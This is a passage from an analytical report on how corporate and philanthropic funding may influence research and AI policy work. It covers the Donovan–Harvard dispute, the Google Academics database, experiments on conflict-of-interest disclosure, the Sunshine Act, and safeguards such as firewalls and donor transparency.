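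On 29 October 2021, Donovan spoke to the Dean's Council, a group of the school's donors. She had recently obtained the internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed. One council member, Elliot Schrage, was Facebook's former head of communications. The complaint alleges that he "monopolized the discussion" and "kept speaking out angrily".

A recording contradicts this. The school showed it to the Chronicle of Higher Education, and Hot Air (2024), a conservative blog, quotes the Chronicle's article at length. Schrage spoke for three minutes, Donovan answered for five and a half without interruption, and Schrage did not speak again. But Donovan doesn't seem to have invented her impression later, because she told colleagues in an email on 8 November 2021 that Schrage had been "very angry with me".

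Donovan wrote that email after receiving one from the dean, Douglas Elmendorf. He asked how anyone could define misinformation without an "independent arbiter of truth", and mentioned that someone had pointed out how little the school's misinformation journal published about Facebook. Donovan recognised Facebook's arguments in these points. Elmendorf's email shows that somebody's doubts about her work had reached him soon after the meeting. It doesn't identify that person, and a sceptical academic with no ties to Facebook might have raised the same points.

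The next month the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised Harvard $500 million for an AI centre. Montgomery (2023) reported in *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* that the Kennedy School received none of the money. A gift of that size had probably been under discussion well before Donovan spoke to the council.

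In August 2022 Elmendorf told Donovan that her project would close. Four days earlier he had attended the wedding of Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, whom he had advised when she was an undergraduate. The project ended in August 2023, and Donovan moved to a tenure-track post at Boston University. In her complaint that November, she argued that Harvard had closed the project to protect donors with ties to Meta, Facebook's parent company.

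Harvard Kennedy School's *Statement by HKS on recent news concerning allegations against the Kennedy School* calls the allegations false. According to the school, faculty members must lead all research projects, the professor who led this one had left, and nobody suitable had the time and interest to take over. It gave the project more than a year to wind down, and most of the team stayed in new roles. Donovan replied that nobody had told her of the rule when she was hired and that Harvard often made exceptions. A spokesman for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said the organization was not involved in her departure, according to Ingram, who interviewed Donovan for the Columbia Journalism Review.

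The best evidence against the complaint is that the Kennedy School put the leaked Facebook documents online. Latanya Sweeney, the professor in charge of the archive, told Montgomery that Meta "exerted no influence" over it. Her team let Meta suggest redactions on security and privacy grounds, but decided for itself which to accept. Harvard could still have published the archive under a professor and been glad to lose an outspoken critic of Facebook, but that is a weaker accusation than the one in the complaint.

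On the public evidence, the faculty rule is a better explanation for the closure than a donor's instruction. But it doesn't fully explain why the school couldn't find anyone to lead a project that, according to the complaint, still had about $3.1 million left from a single gift.

Donovan told Ingram that it made no difference whether Meta pressured Elmendorf or he simply realised that her work would upset donors, since the project closed either way. But it makes a large difference to what an investigator could find, because pressure from Meta might leave messages or witnesses and a dean's own guess about what donors wanted would not.

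According to an email in the complaint, Sweeney suggested in November 2021 leaving Donovan's project off the archive's website, to avoid putting "a target on the project" and giving Facebook a chance to allege bias. This changed how the team presented the archive, but apparently not its contents.

### "Google Academics Inc."

In July 2017 the Google Transparency Project, now called the Tech Transparency Project, published a database of 330 policy papers by authors with Google funding. *Google Academics Inc*, its report, claims that Google paid scholars millions of dollars for papers that supported the company's interests. Google had funded the authors directly in 54% of cases. In the rest, it had funded an institution where they worked or were affiliated.

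The report found that 65% of the papers did not disclose the funding, and that authors failed to disclose direct funding in 26% of cases. These figures conflict if the 26% refers only to directly funded papers, which made up 54% of the total. Even if none of the other 46% had disclosed their funding, the overall rate of nondisclosure would be only about 60% (0.54 × 26% + 46%). The 26% is therefore probably a share of all 330 papers. That would mean nearly half of the directly funded papers (26 of every 54) lacked a disclosure, a worse record for Google's grantees than the 26% figure suggests.

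Scholars began objecting as soon as the database appeared. Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*, published three days later, responds to their complaints.

| Scholar | Objection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Annemarie Bridy | Unpaid affiliate of a Stanford centre that Google funds | Removed two papers |
| Dan Pemstein | Paper had disclosed the funding | Admitted the error |
| Nicolo Zingales | One paper had disclosed the funding, and another predated the Google fellowship | Corrected the first and removed the second |
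| James Losey | Fellowship came three years after the paper | Stopped listing Losey, but kept the paper because of a co-author's fellowship |
| Casey Fiesler and Sarah T. Roberts | Papers came years after small Google fellowships | Kept the papers |
| Barbara van Schewick | Stanford's law school paid for the work, not the Google-funded centre | Kept the papers |

The publisher removed only three papers, less than 1% of the total. Its definition of funding matters more, because it counted every policy paper a researcher wrote after even one fellowship as funded.

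The report also lacks the evidence to support its main claim, that the "overwhelming majority" of the papers tended to support Google's positions. It gives no count, and its description of its method includes no step for recording what each paper argued. It emphasizes a peak in Google-funded antitrust papers in 2012, when American and European regulators were investigating the company. Unfunded scholars probably wrote more about Google and antitrust that year too, but the report doesn't compare funded and unfunded papers.

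The disagreement over former fellows is relevant to AI policy training. The publisher defended counting them by saying that Google awards fellowships to promising students "precisely to influence their thinking". That may be Google's motive, but the publisher offered no evidence that the fellowships had this effect. Fiesler and Roberts had a fair point that a small stipend several years earlier is a weak reason to call a paper Google-funded.

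Stronger evidence came from emails that the Wall Street Journal obtained through public-records requests. *Paying Professors* (Mullins and Nicas, 2017) reported that Google had paid stipends of $5,000 to $400,000 and that some researchers let the company suggest changes before publication, so Google could influence a paper's text. The Fox Business reprint of the article refers to Google's "strategic recruitment of like-minded professors", which would mean that Google selected professors who already agreed with it. It also reports that Microsoft, Qualcomm, Verizon and AT&T had funded academic work against Google.

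In 2016, Oracle, another Google rival, confirmed that it had paid for the Google Transparency Project. Campaign for Accountability, the nonprofit behind the project, was refusing to name its funders at the time (Fortune, 2016). Bridy and Aaron Perzanowski, a law professor whose co-author was in the database, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that groups that claim to expose hidden agendas should be transparent themselves (Bridy and Perzanowski, 2017).

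Oracle's money gives readers a reason to look harder at the publisher's choices, such as how broadly to define funding. The publisher asked readers to treat Google's grantees with the same suspicion. The money doesn't make the database wrong, though, and anyone can check its entries against the papers.

### Critics who kept their funding

Lynn's team is also an example of tolerance, since it criticised monopolies for more than a decade at New America, which Google helped to fund. The think tank also paid for Franklin Foer to write *World Without Mind*, a book that presents large technology companies as a threat. Foer told Cohen that New America distanced itself from the book before publication because its chief fundraiser feared Google's reaction, then promoted it once the row over Lynn began. New America said that people at the relevant meeting remembered it differently. Foer still published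 the book, so any pressure affected its promotion rather than its argument.

Google's *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* argues that many academics in the Campaign's database had criticised the company heavily, and gives three examples, on antitrust, net neutrality and privacy. This is good evidence that a Google grant doesn't guarantee support. But Google says its grants are for discrete pieces of research, so there may have been no money left to withdraw by the time a grantee criticised the company. A better test would be whether critics received a second grant as often as other grantees.

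### Refusing the money

In its early years New America turned down $1 million from Walmart because the gift might have compromised its independence. That was about 7% of the think tank's $14 million revenue in 2008, shortly after this period. Ray Boshara, then a senior member of staff, told Cohen that refusing the gift also meant giving up access to data that New America couldn't otherwise get.

In June 2020, New America's Open Technology Institute announced that it would decline further money from Facebook, after the company left up posts by President Donald Trump that civil rights groups had condemned. New America's *Statement from OTI Director Sarah Morris on Facebook Funding* (2020) doesn't give the amount the institute gave up. The institute still planned to work with Facebook on policy.

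Donovan's complaint gives second-hand accounts of two more cases. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, reportedly told her that he had to return more than $1 million to Facebook after an executive contacted him about his critical comments to the press. At McGill University, a Facebook executive reportedly disparaged Professor Taylor Owen's research during an advisory board meeting. The same executive offered to fund a journalism programme, but McGill declined after Owen warned of a conflict of interest.

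### Why public disputes can't show how common pressure is

The same number of public disputes could come from very different amounts of pressure. Suppose that 1,000 researchers have technology funding. There would be 25 disputes if funders put pressure on 50 of them and half went public, or if funders put pressure on 500 and one in 20 went public.

Some people can go public more easily than others. Lynn had a team willing to leave with him, and Donovan already had another job when she filed her complaint. New America's severance packages include non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which Cohen notes few people can afford to refuse. The public record leaves out junior researchers who sign these agreements, as well as those who take a company's money for years, publish whatever they like and never hear a complaint.

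Funding can also determine who stays at an organisation, even if no one objects to their work. Phil Longman, who spent 18 years at New America and left with Lynn, told Cohen that the think tank came to leave its most original thinkers off the programme at its retreats because donors wouldn't pay for their ideas. "Eventually, if you weren't 'fundable,' you were gone," he said. Longman had taken a side in the dispute, but the process he describes is close to industrial selection.

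## Tests of disclosure, firewalls and other safeguards

After disputes like those at New America and Harvard, organisations often promise to disclose more about their donors or to keep donors further from the work. Researchers have tested disclosure many times, in laboratories and in medicine, with mixed results. Direct evidence about the other safeguards is much scarcer.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

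Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave listeners worse off, even though disclosure should let them discount the advice. The figures below come from Cain's dissertation, which has the same title.

The experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was too high. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, estimators also received a note disclosing it in large bold type.

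| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict suggested $4 more when the estimator knew about it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once the listener has been warned (moral licensing), and may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. Estimators' guesses rose by only $1.33, so they seem to have discounted some of the extra exaggeration, but not enough. Their guesses became less accurate and they earned about a fifth less, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

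The jars held $18.16 on average and most people guessed too low, so exaggerated advice sometimes made estimators more accurate. With disclosure, their average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates varied widely.

Cain therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four local houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000, but advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure had similar effects on earnings.

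*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses later experiments in which disclosure did help. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it also did so when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found the same effect in medical settings, where professional norms put patients first.

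Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonest advice too easy to spot. For example, Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, and listeners often learned afterwards that the advice had been outside it. Church and Kuang accepted that the threat of punishment might deter advisers less in real life, where even honest advice can turn out badly.

Cain has a stake in the original finding, but the objection is reasonable and applies to policy advice. A congressional fellow has a reputation to protect, but won't find out at the end of the year which policy on licensing AI companies was correct, so a biased fellow could go on sincerely believing that the advice was sound.

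Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse, because refusing may look like accusing the adviser of bias. Cain and Banker cite research in which people felt less of this pressure when they could decline without the adviser seeing. An aide may therefore find it easier to ignore a think tank's report than advice from a fellow in the same office.

### Funding labels on research

*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether readers discount research when they know who paid for it. The researchers gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. Each doctor read three summaries, which differed in quality. One named a drug company as the funder, one named the US National Institutes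 of Health (NIH) and one named no funder.

The doctors recognised the better trials, but among trials of the same quality, they were less willing to believe and act on company-funded ones. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician.

According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors were ignoring good evidence, and argued that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, replied that it could be rational to trust industry-funded trials somewhat less, because readers can't see the results a company chose not to publish. Oostrom's work on unpublished trials supports this. But readers can't tell from a funding label how much less to trust a trial.

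Two studies of other doctors found little or no reaction to labels. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials. Confidence was 0.4 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 when the summary named the funder and the authors' conflicts (95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4). The study could detect only a large effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found no effect of disclosing the funder. The American doctors may have reacted more because they saw all three labels and could compare them, while each French doctor read a single summary.

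Disclosures are also often missing or wrong, as in the AI policy paper with unlisted company affiliations. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites a study of 270 American authors of medical guidelines, 37% of whom declared no conflicts but had received money from industry. At medical conferences, speakers showed the slide listing their conflicts for a median of two seconds.

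### The Open Payments register

A public register can collect payment data from companies instead of relying on recipients to declare their own conflicts. Since August 2013, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act has required American drug and device companies to report nearly all payments to doctors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments, and says the 2025 data contain 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion.

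The Physician Payments Sunshine Act seems to have reduced prescribing of some brand-name drugs. In *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Li, Wu and colleagues compared doctors in New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island with doctors across the border in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws. New prescriptions of brand-name statins, which lower cholesterol, fell by 7% relative to the comparison group, and by 15% among the third of doctors whose prescriptions had cost the most.

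The fall was largest after companies began reporting payments but before anyone could look them up, so patients can't have caused it by reading the register. Doctors may have turned down payments they didn't want published, or companies may have offered fewer.

Studies of the earlier Massachusetts law had similar results. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, found fewer prescriptions in all three drug classes they examined. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, Chao and Larkin found that prescriptions of marketed drugs fell by about 4% at academic medical centres but did not change significantly among the doctors who took the most money.

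In 2021 Open Payments began to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but this extension of the national law had almost no effect on their generic prescribing. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, found that the generic share of these clinicians' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors. About 85% of these clinicians' prescriptions were already generic, so there was limited room for improvement.

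Companies also changed what they paid for. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) found that four large drug companies bought meals for fewer doctors after the Act, but found no clear change in travel payments. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* (Rhee, Stanic and Ross, 2020) compared surgeons who were new to disclosure with orthopaedic surgeons, whose payments were already public. Relative to payments to orthopaedic surgeons, those to the newly covered surgeons became more numerous but lower in value, with no clear change in research payments.

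Few patients use the register. The share of Americans who knew payment information was public rose only from 9.8% in 2014 to 12.9% in 2016, according to *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry*. Yet publishing payments may have reduced trust in doctors generally. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) found that people's trust in their own doctor fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, whether or not they knew that the doctor had taken money. The comparison group had only 144 people, and a fall of that size may not matter much in practice.

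A similar register for AI policy would probably do most to discourage small payments that would embarrass the recipient. It would have less effect on salaries and large grants, which funders and recipients often announce proudly. It could also make congressional offices warier of all outside experts, including those who take no money from companies or foundations.

### What firewalls leave open

A firewall is a set of rules that stops a funder from directing the work it pays for. The funder might give unrestricted grants, let an independent panel select the fellows or grantees, or guarantee researchers the right to publish results it dislikes.

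Publication rights address selective publication, which explained most of the sponsorship effect in the drug trials Oostrom studied. But these rights protect only researchers who want to publish, and a think tank could still decide not to publish a critical report.

Even a nearly perfect firewall may not prevent influence. In the Munich experiment, gifts had a large effect even though the givers never learned what the recipients chose. Firewalls also leave funders free to choose whom to support, as the sponsors of Henry Manne's course for judges did.

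Firewalls also do not remove a centre's wish for another grant. Suppose an unrestricted five-year grant covers 80% of a centre's budget. In the first year, the staff can safely publish something the funder dislikes. By the fourth year, the rules are the same, but the staff may lose their jobs if the funder doesn't renew the grant. A permanent endowment would solve this, but the funder could no longer withdraw its money if the work became poor.

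Selection panels have a similar limit. A donor who chooses a programme because of its staff and outlook doesn't need to choose the fellows. A panel of former fellows may also prefer people who approach AI as they do, which would be a form of industrial selection.

### Mixed funding and conference sponsors

A think tank with several funders risks less by offending one of them. If it loses one of ten equal donors, it has to make cuts, but if it loses its only donor, it might close. Donors can also pay into a pooled fund that someone else distributes, which gives recipients less reason to please any particular donor.

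Pooling money from several donors works as a safeguard only if the donors want different things. A report calling for slower AI development could upset five AI companies at once, and one dismissing catastrophic risk could upset Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Pooling can also make money harder to trace, as with Horizon's grant to AAAS.

Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* examined sponsors of the 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. The conferences had many sponsors, but most of the biggest came from a single industry. The ten sponsors that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind, but no nonprofits or government agencies. A company that gave $50,000 or more to one 2021 conference could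 receive 34 benefits, including publicity and access to attendees.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied in a comment that the article presented no evidence of control over research. At the conferences Dietterich had helped to run, registration fees covered all core costs. Sponsors paid for things such as student travel grants, which the organisers could cut if the money disappeared. This is one researcher's account, but it suggests a sensible rule of paying for essentials with money that no sponsor can withdraw.

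A think tank could follow this rule by using company money for events and paying permanent staff from other sources. A placement fellowship would have more difficulty, because the fellow's salary is its main cost.

### Limits on what fellows work on

The Senate's ban on fellows working on their funders' interests removes, in principle, the most direct conflict of interest. The case of the American Nuclear Society's fellow suggests that someone must also enforce it.

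A strict recusal rule could defeat the purpose of an AI fellowship. A fellow with OpenAI funding would have to avoid AI safety, copyright and probably data centres. The office would lose its expert on the subjects it wanted help with, and might ask a company lobbyist instead. The rule also works poorly for foundation funding, because a foundation may have strong opinions about a bill without belonging to an affected industry.

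A narrower limit seems better. Fellows could explain the technology on any subject but not draft or negotiate a bill on which their funder has taken a public position. They would still have some influence through their explanations. Alternatively, AI companies could help pay for fellows in agriculture or medicine, while funders with no stake in AI pay for the AI specialists. In the 2023 AAAS cohort, by contrast, corporate funders supported only the AI specialists.

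### Public money

Government funding would remove the dependence on companies and foundations. Public routes into AI policy are hard to count because many train scientists in general. AAAS's main fellowship, which is partly federally funded, placed nearly eight times as many people in 2023–24 as there are in Horizon's 2026 cohort. But it covers every field of science, so probably far fewer of its fellows worked on AI.

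Replacing private money in the placement fellowships would not cost much. The salaries of Horizon's 35 fellows for 2026 would total about $4.6 million at $130,000 each. Congress could also spend the money on permanent experts, who would not need to look for another job after a year.

Governments also have interests and can withdraw support, as Congress did when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. An agency that trains its own AI experts may prefer people who want the agency to have more power. Dietterich argued that the National Science Foundation is fairly well insulated from politics because other scientists review its grant applications. Peer review suits research grants better than congressional fellowships, since members of Congress will want to choose their own advisers.

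### What AI policy organisations publish about donors

Fellowships and research organisations differ widely in what they make public about their funding.

| Organisation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Amounts and purposes of its Coefficient Giving grants |
| New America | Amount and purpose of each donor's gifts |
| HIIG | Yearly breakdown of its grants |
| GovAI | Names of its main funders |
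| AAAS, 2023 AI cohort | Names of the corporate funders and their combined share |
| Horizon | A policy of refusing company money; its largest 2024 grants came through charities that can conceal the original donor |

New America's approach is the most useful of these because readers can see whether a donor gave a token amount or paid for the project they are reading about. But aides have to look for the information, and most won't do that for every briefing. A line on the front of each report could name the largest funders, their shares of the budget and when their grants end.

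Congressional offices could request the same details about each fellow's programme, since the Project On Government Oversight found no rule requiring programmes to disclose their own funding sources. Programmes that receive money through donor-advised funds would also have to ask who recommended the grants, and return any grant whose donor refused to be named.
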